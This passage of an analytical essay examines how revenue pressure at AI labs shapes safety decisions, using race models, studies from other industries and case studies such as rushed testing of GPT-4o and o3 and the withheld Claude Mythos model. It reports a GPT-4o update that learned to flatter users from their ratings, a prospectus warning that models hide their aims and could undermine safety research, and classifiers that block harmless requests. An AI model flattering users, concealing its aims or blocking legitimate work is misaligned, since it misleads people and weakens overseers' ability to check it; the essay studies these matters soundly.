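They put the first quantity at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of training methods have each been tripling every year. They put the last at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. The middle quantity therefore has to be at least 0.15, meaning each extra point on the index must make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

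The actual figure seems to be about 9% at most. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still unclear. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out at a compounded gain of 9% per point. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold gain is an overestimate, but that the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

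This calculation leaves out the sales revenue that pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues include it in a fuller version of the model, and they consider it obvious that this feedback is already happening in individual companies. If so, revenue before AGI matters because it raises the chance of reaching AGI at all.

Investors can supply the money instead, as they have for SSI. Cunningham and colleagues write that labs fund their budgets mostly with outside investment, which depends on what investors expect rather than on what customers currently spend. That is still true of OpenAI but much less so of Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue covered nearly all of its operating expenses.

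A lab could also achieve recursive self-improvement without gaining the rewards expected from AGI. AI might improve very quickly at work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, while remaining less useful elsewhere. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Opposition to data centres could also slow progress. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American projects were cancelled after local protests.

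If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's business plan rests on recursive self-improvement, the plan depends on "closing the loop", which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as the stage at which AI agents could build and train new models themselves. A rival that reached this stage first could take Anthropic's existing customers, so Anthropic would have to pursue it to protect its current sales as well as for the distant payoff of AGI.

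The prospectus's warning about losing to rivals is weaker evidence of such a plan than it looks, because a prospectus has to list what could go wrong. Anthropic also earned $17.0 billion in a quarter when the feedback from recursive self-improvement was probably still too weak to sustain itself. It has a business without recursive self-improvement, although it might lose that business if someone else achieves it.

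### What is good for investors and what is good for everyone

A project can be worth funding for the world as a whole but not for its investors, even if everyone agrees on the odds. Suppose the $900 billion buys a 20% chance of the $20 trillion prize, and the lab would keep a tenth of it. That chance is worth $4 trillion to the world but only $400 billion to the lab's investors, which is less than the $900 billion spent, so they should refuse to fund the project.

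But some of a lab's profit might come out of wages that other people lose, so $1 trillion for shareholders could be a much smaller gain for the world, or none. Investors also can't lose more than they put in, while a catastrophe could kill people who never bought a share. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

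If AGI would add $12 trillion a year to world output, delaying it by a year would cost the world $12 trillion. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the world economy is worth $2,400 trillion if valued at 20 times its annual output. A catastrophe that ended the economy would destroy at least that much, even without counting the value of people's lives. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the chance of such a catastrophe by more than half a percentage point.

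A lab acting alone would reach a different answer. Suppose that waiting a year would reduce its chance of winning $2 trillion from 25% to 15%, costing its shareholders $200 billion on average. If the delay also cut the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, that would save them at most $10 billion on average. They would also care about their own lives, but if a rival carried on, the lab's delay might not make anyone much safer.

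### Racing or caution

People who agree that AGI would be the most valuable technology ever built can therefore disagree about how quickly to build it, because that depends on several other beliefs.

| Question | Answer that favours racing | Answer that favours caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long would the first lab's lead last? | For good, or for many years | A few months |
| Would more time make a catastrophe less likely? | No, or the risk is tiny anyway | Yes, because researchers could find better safeguards |
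| What would rivals do if one lab slowed down? | Carry on, with less care | Accept the same limits |
| What would a delay cost? | Many lives that AGI could have saved | Little, because the benefits would come later |

Fast recursive self-improvement can be a reason either to race or to slow down. It would make the lead more valuable, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that it would also leave less time to put safeguards in place. Anthropic acknowledges that AI able to build its own successors might make it harder for people to stay in control.

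SSI promises on its website to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, Fortune reported. Giving up products removes the pressure from customers, but a lab still has a reason to hurry if it believes the first to reach AGI will take all the rewards.

Anthropic has argued for caution while continuing to compete. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell its shares, it called for an industry-wide pause in AI development. Nolan (2026) reported that it planned to bring policymakers, researchers and civil society together to discuss recursive self-improvement. Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such announcements as a business strategy, and that some people doubted whether Elon Musk and others would ever slow down.

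A company could sincerely want a joint pause but refuse to stop alone, since doing so could lose it the prize without preventing the catastrophe. It could also call for a pause because it expected nobody to agree and so had nothing to lose. The prospectus does not show which is true of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, it commits Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but makes slowing down conditional on the rest of the industry doing the same. He also thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that the company sounds normal to investors.

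## How the need for revenue enters a safety decision

A lab's safety decisions are usually about how long to test a finished model, which requests it should refuse, and how much compute to spend on making the next one safer. Extra caution usually costs money, which is harder to accept for a lab that needs revenue soon.

### What an extra month of testing costs

Suppose a lab earns $17 billion a quarter, as Nolan reports Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, and expects a new model to add 20% to its revenue. The lab earns about $5.7 billion a month, so each month of delay costs it about $1.1 billion in sales.

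Suppose also that an accident with the new model would cost the lab $50 billion in compensation and lost business, and would cost society $1 trillion in total. Waiting is worthwhile if

fall in the accident's probability × cost of the accident > cost of the delay

Waiting another month to test the model benefits the lab only if it cuts the probability of an accident by more than 2.3 percentage points, while society benefits from any cut above 0.11 points. If the month would reduce the probability from 2% to 1%, waiting would save the lab $500 million on average but cost it $1.1 billion, so the lab would release the model, even though waiting would save society $10 billion on average.

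The lab and society disagree because other people would bear $950 billion of the damage. The revenue at stake determines how much risk the lab will accept. If the new model added only 2% to sales, the lab would wait even if waiting cut the risk by just 0.23 points.

The result also depends on how much the lab has to lose.

| Whose decision, and what changes in the example | Cut in probability that justifies a month's delay |
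| --- | --- |
| Lab, no change | 2.3 points |
| Lab, counting lost profit at a 60% margin instead of lost sales | 1.4 points |
| Lab, if an accident would halve a market value of $1.5 trillion | 0.15 points |
| Lab close to bankruptcy, whose shares are worth $5 billion | 23 points |
| Society, no change | 0.11 points |
| Society, if customers also lose $2 of benefit for each dollar of delayed sales | 0.34 points |

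A lab that is short of money may take greater risks than one that is making a lot of it. If a lab is nearly bankrupt, its shareholders have little left to lose, so they might prefer an early release that could save the company, even if it was dangerous. Shareholders in a lab worth $1.5 trillion, the value implied by Anthropic's offer price, have a strong reason to avoid an accident that could halve that value.

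A lab's sales team can estimate how much revenue the lab would lose by delaying a model's release for a month, but nobody can measure whether a month of testing would cut the chance of an unprecedented accident by 0.1 percentage points or by 3. Managers who want to release the model can therefore easily justify it with a low but plausible estimate of how much testing would reduce the risk.

### Customers, investors and staff

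A lab can also lose existing customers because of a delay. If a rival took 2% of the lab's business and kept it for a year, the lab would lose about $1.4 billion, more than the sales it lost by waiting. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, gives an example of a lab losing business to a rival. Microsoft had used only OpenAI's models in its office software, but switched after finding that Claude was better with spreadsheets and presentations. Kahn writes that most businesses would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on important tasks.

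Safeguards can also reduce sales after the release. Anthropic uses separate AI models, called classifiers, to screen users' requests and Claude's answers. Such classifiers use compute and sometimes block harmless requests, which can send customers to a less cautious rival.

Investors can add pressure because they pay for growth that has not happened yet. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price costs shareholders $15 billion, about 13 times the sales lost to a month's delay. The lab loses no cash when its shares fall, but it has to give new investors a larger stake to raise the same amount. That matters more to OpenAI than to Anthropic because OpenAI still needs new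 money to cover its losses.

The companies that supply compute have a similar interest. A cloud company that builds data centres for a lab expects the lab to sell the models it trains there. If the lab kept its best models off the market, the cloud company could offer its next data centre to a competitor.

Many of the people who make safety decisions also own shares. Freedman noted in *Anthropic files for IPO* that the stock market listings of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could make many employees very wealthy. An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a delay cut the share price by 2%. The same engineer could lose millions after a serious accident, so owning shares can also encourage caution. Which incentive is stronger depends on when staff can sell. An employee who plans to sell within six months would lose money from a delay now but not from an accident two years later.

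Wealth might also make some employees more independent, because someone who no longer needs a salary risks less by objecting to a release or resigning over it.

### Chips for customers or for safety research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among customers, research to make AI more capable, and research to make it safer. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which means the company can move chips from one use to another. Anthropic also says that demand for compute has usually exceeded what the company has.

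When customers want more compute than a lab has, each chip a safety researcher uses is one a customer would have paid for. Anthropic earned almost seven dollars for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so moving 1% of its compute, worth $90 million, from safety research to customers could have brought in about $600 million. That is an upper estimate, because the next customer may pay less than the average one.

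A lab could also get chips for safety work by taking them from capability research. If it spends nearly three quarters of its compute budget on research, as Anthropic seems to, it could do this without turning away customers. It would then finish its next model later, so it would still lose revenue, but months after moving the chips.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of what the chips could achieve. It covers an 18-month takeoff in which AI increasingly does its own research. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers, and Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe under that split. In the model, raising the safety share to 14.8% by taking compute from customers reduces the chance to 58%, and using most of the extra safety compute early reduces it to 51%. Under either plan, customers lose about 11.5% of the service they would otherwise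 have received during the takeoff. If revenue fell in proportion, a lab earning $68 billion a year would lose almost $8 billion a year.

The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and many experts would consider it far too high. If the risk starts at 25%, the early plan reduces it to 14%. Gan also assumed a value for the productivity of safety research, chosen to fit the same example.

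### Models of a race between labs

A lab has less reason to wait if it expects competitors to carry on. Economists and AI researchers have modelled this problem formally, and the best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

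A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level s times e, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now has an extra chance ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

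s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. It rises with μ, because capability then matters more relative to cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies the formulas with μ = 1, which makes dropping all precautions worth as much as the largest possible gap in capability.

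| Probability of disaster when teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The surprising result is that teams are safest when they don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close will take more risks to stay ahead.

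A need for revenue acts like enmity in this model. If a lab would go bankrupt when a rival won, its e is close to 1. Alphabet's e is lower because it has other profits, and lower still when the rival is Anthropic, in which it owns shares. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits they make. Such a promise lowers e because a team gains less by beating its rival. With two teams that know each other's capability, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 raises each team's average payoff from 0.17 to 0.44, so both would have a reason to make the promise if they could trust each other.

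In this simplified model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others. There is only one prize, no team earns anything before it is won, and precautions never improve the product. Later models have changed some of these assumptions.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers advance over many rounds. Developers who take safety precautions pay for them and move slowly, while those who skip them move faster but risk a setback that affects only them. The model therefore fits a faulty product better than a global disaster. In this model, developers' interests conflict with the public's only under some combinations of risk and race length, so safety rules don't always help.

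*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop technology at any time and respond to each other. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, which advances at a fixed rate. When the danger is low, the firms always race. When it is high, they hold back in the model's main equilibria without any government telling them to, because each wants to keep its profits. At intermediate levels of danger, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

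A simplified case shows how much danger profit-seeking firms might accept. Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 5% if they advanced only as fast as safety work, and that racing carries a constant risk of disaster. They would be better off holding back together only if that risk exceeded about 5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses, so a government that also counted deaths would want the firms to slow down at a much lower risk.

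In this model, impatient firms are more likely to race. A firm that must pay its bills soon values this year's profit far more than profit ten years away, so it has less reason to protect that later profit from a disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance made teams safer. The results differ because of whether firms can respond to each other. In a single contest, a team can use information to judge how close its rival is, but when the contest is long, a firm can also notice that a rival has broken an understanding and speed up in response. AI labs release models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better on this point, provided that labs can see what their rivals have not made public.

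Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons that labs race. Each lab wants the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the main scenario, three competing labs finish a takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the risk would be about 4%.

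Removing the contest for the prize first would close more than 90% of the gap in risk. Removing it second would close less, and the average of the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the initial risk is 25%. This can't prove that real labs race for the prize, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model's labs would spend half their compute on research. It shows that if labs race despite so much danger to themselves, something strong has to be pushing them.

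Lost sales alone would not give a lab enough reason to race. In Gan's scenario, if one lab slowed down enough to finish a month later, the chance of catastrophe would fall by roughly 0.7 percentage points. Because a catastrophe would destroy the lab, that reduction is worth about $10 billion to a lab valued at $1.5 trillion, or nine times the $1.1 billion in sales from the earlier example. A lab that raced anyway would have to be more worried about losing its future to a rival than a month's revenue.

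Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals slow down only partially. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, it would not slow the race.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a developer's own interest. It objects to treating the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that people overestimate the reward for winning. This is a good argument when a developer's rivals are still undecided, but a weaker one once they are racing.

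Experiments with people support part of the theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the payoffs of a similar two-company game. Against a safe rival, a company earns 1.0 per round by playing safe and 2.4 by playing unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, those payoffs fall to 0.6 and 2.0. Unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. On these payoffs alone, a company facing an unsafe rival would do better by playing unsafe throughout unless its chance of losing everything was above 70%. Games like this measure how people respond to rewards the experimenters chose, not how large the rewards for unsafe work are at a real lab.

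### Financial pressure in other industries

Other industries have enough accidents for economists to measure the effect of financial pressure on safety directly. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose used data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 to compare each airline's accident rate with its operating margin the year before. She found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. An operating margin five percentage points higher was associated with roughly 5% fewer accidents the following year.

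Low profits may not have caused all of those accidents, since a badly run airline could both lose money and crash more often. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) tried to separate the effect of money from that of management. They matched injury records from US workplaces with the accounts of the companies that owned them. They then looked at changes in cash that had little to do with how well managers ran the workplace, such as a temporary tax break in 2004 for companies that brought foreign profits home. Injury rates fell after companies gained cash and rose after they lost it. Companies with more debt also had more injuries.

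Profitable companies can come under pressure too. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found injury rates 5% to 15% higher at companies that just met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them easily. Managers seem to have met the forecasts partly by giving staff more work and cutting discretionary spending. This may be the most relevant of the three findings because Anthropic now has shareholders who will judge its results every quarter.

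These studies make it plausible that money affects safety at AI labs, but the size of the effect could be very different from that at airlines. Airlines had to meet government safety standards whatever their profits, which limited how far they could cut safety spending, while AI labs have fewer binding rules. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin of −109% is far below a normal airline's, and it comes from spending on growth while investors are still willing to fund it. A better comparison would be an airline losing money because it was buying hundreds of new planes.

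A company also has less reason to prevent harm to strangers than to its own workers. When workers are injured, it pays part of the cost through compensation, lost working time and higher wages for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies short of cash still allowed more injuries, even though companies with more injuries were worth less.

Even a small effect could matter if the possible accident were large enough. If financial pressure raised the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 2% to 2.1%, the expected cost to society would rise by $1 billion.

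### Whether safety sells

Revenue can also make a lab more careful. Dario Amodei told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability", and that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and what companies wanted to buy. A bank wants a model that follows instructions, protects confidential data and doesn't invent figures. Research on making models do what people intend helps with all of these.

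Some customers seem to choose a model partly for its security. An executive at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. By December 2025, Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number on course to spend over $100,000 a year had risen sevenfold in twelve months. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated from a survey that Anthropic had about a third of the business market and OpenAI had 25%. OpenAI disputed those figures.

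But Kahn attributes most of this success to Claude's performance on work that businesses care about, above all coding. Figma, a design software company, chose Claude because it wrote better code. An executive at IBM said a product built only on Claude would probably have been too expensive. Mowshowitz also attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to its models' performance, not their safety. Since Anthropic's models were well regarded for safety and also very good at coding, we can't tell from its sales how much customers would pay for safety alone.

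A small increase in revenue might be enough to cover the cost of a delay. In the example at the start of this section, a month's delay costs $1.1 billion. If a reputation for safety raised the lab's yearly revenue of $68 billion by 1.7%, the increase would cover that cost within a year. But if customers can't tell whether a lab used the month well, a lab that only advertised its caution could gain the same reputation for less.

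Selling to businesses may also avoid some harms that consumer products encourage. Amodei argued that a company that depends on advertising has a reason to make its product addictive, whereas a business customer wants its employees to finish their work. The incentive is real, though the argument favors Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses.

The risk of lawsuits gives a lab another reason to be careful. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case with authors whose books it had taken from pirated libraries, and Kahn writes that losing in court might have bankrupted it. A court could also order a lab to pay people its models had injured. This threat grows with revenue, because victims can collect far more from a company with $100 billion in the bank than from a start-up with none.

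The threat of liability weakens as the damage grows. No lab could pay for a $1 trillion accident, so victims or taxpayers would bear whatever losses exceeded the lab's assets. Insurance can cover only part of those losses. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would also have to prove that a particular model caused their loss, which could be difficult if a criminal had used several models.

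Finally, revenue pays for safety research. Studying the most capable models requires access to them and a lot of compute, and a lab that ran out of money would have neither. This was part of the reasoning behind Anthropic, a commercial company whose founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much weight on commercial products.

A growing lab spends more on capability too, so its safety work may not catch up. In Gan's compute model, safety knowledge depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the total amount. A lab that grew tenfold and kept its safety share at 5% would learn about safety no faster, but its models would improve sooner. The model may be too pessimistic, since more compute lets safety researchers run larger experiments. But a lab that defends its sales as a way to pay for safety should be able to show that the safety share isn't shrinking.

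### Harms that buyers cannot see

Customers can reward a lab for preventing a harm only if they can detect the harm and care about it. The harms AI models might cause vary widely in both respects.

| Harm | Who mainly suffers | Can a buyer see the risk in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers or faulty code | The customer | Usually, by trying the model |
| Leaked company secrets | The customer and its clients | Partly, through security tests |
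| A chatbot that people find hard to stop using | The user | Rarely |
| Fraud or hacking by another customer | Strangers | No |
| Help with making a biological weapon | The public | No |
| A model that escapes its developer's control | Everyone | No |

The need for revenue works in favour of safety in the first two rows. A company that finds mistakes in Claude's code can switch to another model the same day. But in the third row, the harm can increase sales, because people who overuse a chatbot may also pay more for it.

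The victims in the fourth row are often not customers. Kahn reports that Anthropic's investigators found Chinese hackers using Claude to break into critical infrastructure in Vietnam, and North Korean fraudsters using it to get technology jobs at American companies. An ordinary business that bought Claude would not have noticed either case. Anthropic spent money to find them and then lost whatever the hackers and fraudsters were paying. This may have protected its reputation, but a lab that never looked would not have had to explain such misuse until a victim discovered it.

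Some businesses do ask about the last two rows. Kahn writes that many think Claude is harder to trick into giving instructions for a biological weapon, and a bank might not want to be associated with a model that gives them out. But the bank would suffer only a small part of the damage from an attack, so it has little reason to pay much more for a model that reduces the risk.

Loss of control is the hardest of these risks for buyers to influence, because it can begin before a lab sells anything and buyers can't detect a misaligned model if the lab itself can't. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It adds that models have become better at hiding their aims and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result", Nolan reported.

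Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. This would better inform the public and lawmakers, but it would affect a lab's revenue only if customers cared about harm to strangers or lawmakers made the lab pay for that harm.

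## Releases, delays and pauses since 2024

Labs rarely explain how they weighed sales against safety when they released a model. Since 2024, though, staff, outside testers and the labs themselves have revealed enough about some decisions to compare what the lab knew about the risk with what it stood to gain. Critics blame commercial pressure for two rushed rounds of testing, a late safety report and an update that flattered users. Labs have also withheld a model, deliberately weakened one and paused training.

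### Shorter tests for GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that the safety team had squeezed its tests into a single week to meet the launch date. One source said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team, also unnamed, agreed that the tests had taken a week but said this had been long enough to finish them. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for staff.

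Both sides therefore accept that the schedule was short but disagree about whether it mattered. The Wall Street Journal later reported, again citing unnamed people, that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's safety report, published in August 2024, rated the model's persuasiveness just inside "medium" risk, a level at which the company's rules permitted release. In 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, arguing among other things that it had rushed GPT-4o's testing. OpenAI denies responsibility. The tests it squeezed into a week mostly covered dangers such as weapons and hacking, so more time on them might not have revealed how the model behaved in long conversations with a distressed person.

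A year later, the Financial Times reported a similar complaint about o3, a reasoning model. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said the company now gave them days for work that used to take months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months. Some had less than a week with o3. TechBriefly attributes the hurry to competition, especially from makers of open-weight models, such as China's DeepSeek. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

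If testers take two months on average to find a hidden capability, and are equally likely to find it on any day, they will find only about one in nine such capabilities in a week. This estimate is a guess from a single example, and automated tests have made some of the work much faster since GPT-4.

The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 and invited safety researchers to apply for early access, so some people could study earlier versions for months. But the testers also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested a less advanced version than the one it released. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made a milder complaint under its own name, writing when o3 came out that it had done its tests in a relatively short time.

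### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model. It did not publish a model card, the report that describes a model's limits and safety test results. Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct later that year, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Nolan and Kahn (2025) set out the wording of each promise in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Under the White House commitments, Google had to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the best existing models.

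Google said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It would not say whether it had given the model to the British or American government's testers. Google also told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental. The model card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, and outside experts told TechCrunch that it had too little detail for them to judge the model's risks.

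Google's late report is the best-documented of the alleged lapses, because anyone could read the promises and see that the report was missing. It is also one of the mildest, since the delay doesn't mean that Google skipped the tests, and nobody has shown that the model was dangerous. But customers used the model for three weeks while outsiders couldn't check Google's account of it.

Nolan and Kahn also note that OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports from web searches, weeks after the tool's launch, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told them that companies felt more pressure than before to be "the first" and "the best". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought that labs unable to keep such basic promises must be releasing models too quickly.

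### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and on 2 May it published an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong.

After the first stage of training, a lab scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the model learned to agree more. OpenAI said the ratings had weakened the part of the score that had been limiting flattery.

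User approval then influenced the decision to release. OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to weigh their impressions against good test results. It released the new version, and later called this the wrong decision. In November 2025, The New York Times reported, based on interviews with current and former employees, that this version had also done well in tests because people were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

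The evidence here is stronger than for the testing of GPT-4o or o3, because OpenAI itself admitted the mistake. The case also shows that a commercial interest can weaken safety without anyone deciding to put money ahead of users' wellbeing. OpenAI measured what users liked, which is closely related to what they will pay for, but had no comparable measure of the harm.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not sell its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals could have used the same ability to break into computers. Anthropic instead gave access to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, so they could find and repair flaws in important software first. Willison (2026), an independent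 software developer, says in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the restriction was justified.

When Anthropic withheld Mythos, its run-rate revenue had just reached $30 billion and it was reportedly preparing to sell shares, according to *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026). Dario Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in June that withholding the model had hurt the company commercially (*Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He also said that an earlier decision to end access to its models in China had cost several hundred million dollars.

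Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but suspected a further reason for withholding Mythos. He told Nolan that Anthropic probably didn't have enough chips to offer such a large model to everyone. If he was right, withholding it may have cost Anthropic very little. Early estimates suggested that Anthropic could charge about five times as much for Mythos as for Opus, its previous best model. If Mythos also takes five times as much computing to run, an hour of chip time brings in the same revenue with either model. Anthropic would then lose no revenue by withholding Mythos, provided customers already wanted more of Opus than its chips could supply.

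If Anthropic had had enough spare chips, delaying Mythos could have cost it a lot of revenue. It released a version with stronger safeguards in June, about two months after the announcement. If an immediate release would have added 20% to revenue, the delay would have cost about $1.5 billion at the second quarter's rate. The actual cost was probably between zero and that amount. In the same interview, Amodei denied that Anthropic had bought too little compute by any reasonable standard, but he also said that revenue had more than tripled in a quarter, far faster than the company had planned.

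Anthropic limited Mythos to defensive security work and offered to pay the first $100 million of the participants' costs. A shortage of chips doesn't explain whom it let in, because a lab that only lacked capacity could have sold access to the highest bidders. Anthropic (2026) made a similar distinction in October, when it opened three levels of access to its models' advanced hacking abilities for security professionals who pass its checks. Ordinary customers get models that block more requests.

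Publicity is another possible motive. Paulo Shakarian, a computer scientist at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the project "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", who help decide which AI their companies buy. A company about to sell shares also gains from telling investors that its product is almost too powerful to release. But Anthropic could have gotten most of that publicity by releasing the model with a warning, so the publicity doesn't show that the danger was a pretext.

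Some delays in 2026 are weak evidence of the labs' motives, because the government initiated them. Nolan (2026) reported in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* that the Trump administration cut off access in June after a warning from Amazon's chief executive and fears of unauthorised Chinese use. Later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026).

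### Models that a lab cannot take back

Within days, OpenAI was able to withdraw the update that made its model flatter users, because the model ran on its own computers. A lab can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model), because anyone can keep a copy. Anyone can also remove the safeguards, so the lab has to deal with dangerous abilities before release.

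The Chinese lab Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this had lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model that was much better at hacking than the previous one.

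The commercial cost was probably small. Security firms might want a model that can imitate attackers, but most businesses buy AI for other work. Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers and governments. The figures are Moonshot's own. Buyers can't easily check what the company left out of the training data, though anyone with the weights can test how well the finished model hacks.

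OpenAI faced a similar choice in July 2025, when Altman delayed an open-weight model for the second time in four weeks. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reported that Altman wanted more safety tests because the company could not retract the weights once they were released. Moonshot released Kimi K2 the same week, so OpenAI lost some attention by waiting. The delay cost it little revenue, since people can run an open-weight model without paying OpenAI. OpenAI released the model in early August, less than four weeks after announcing the indefinite delay.

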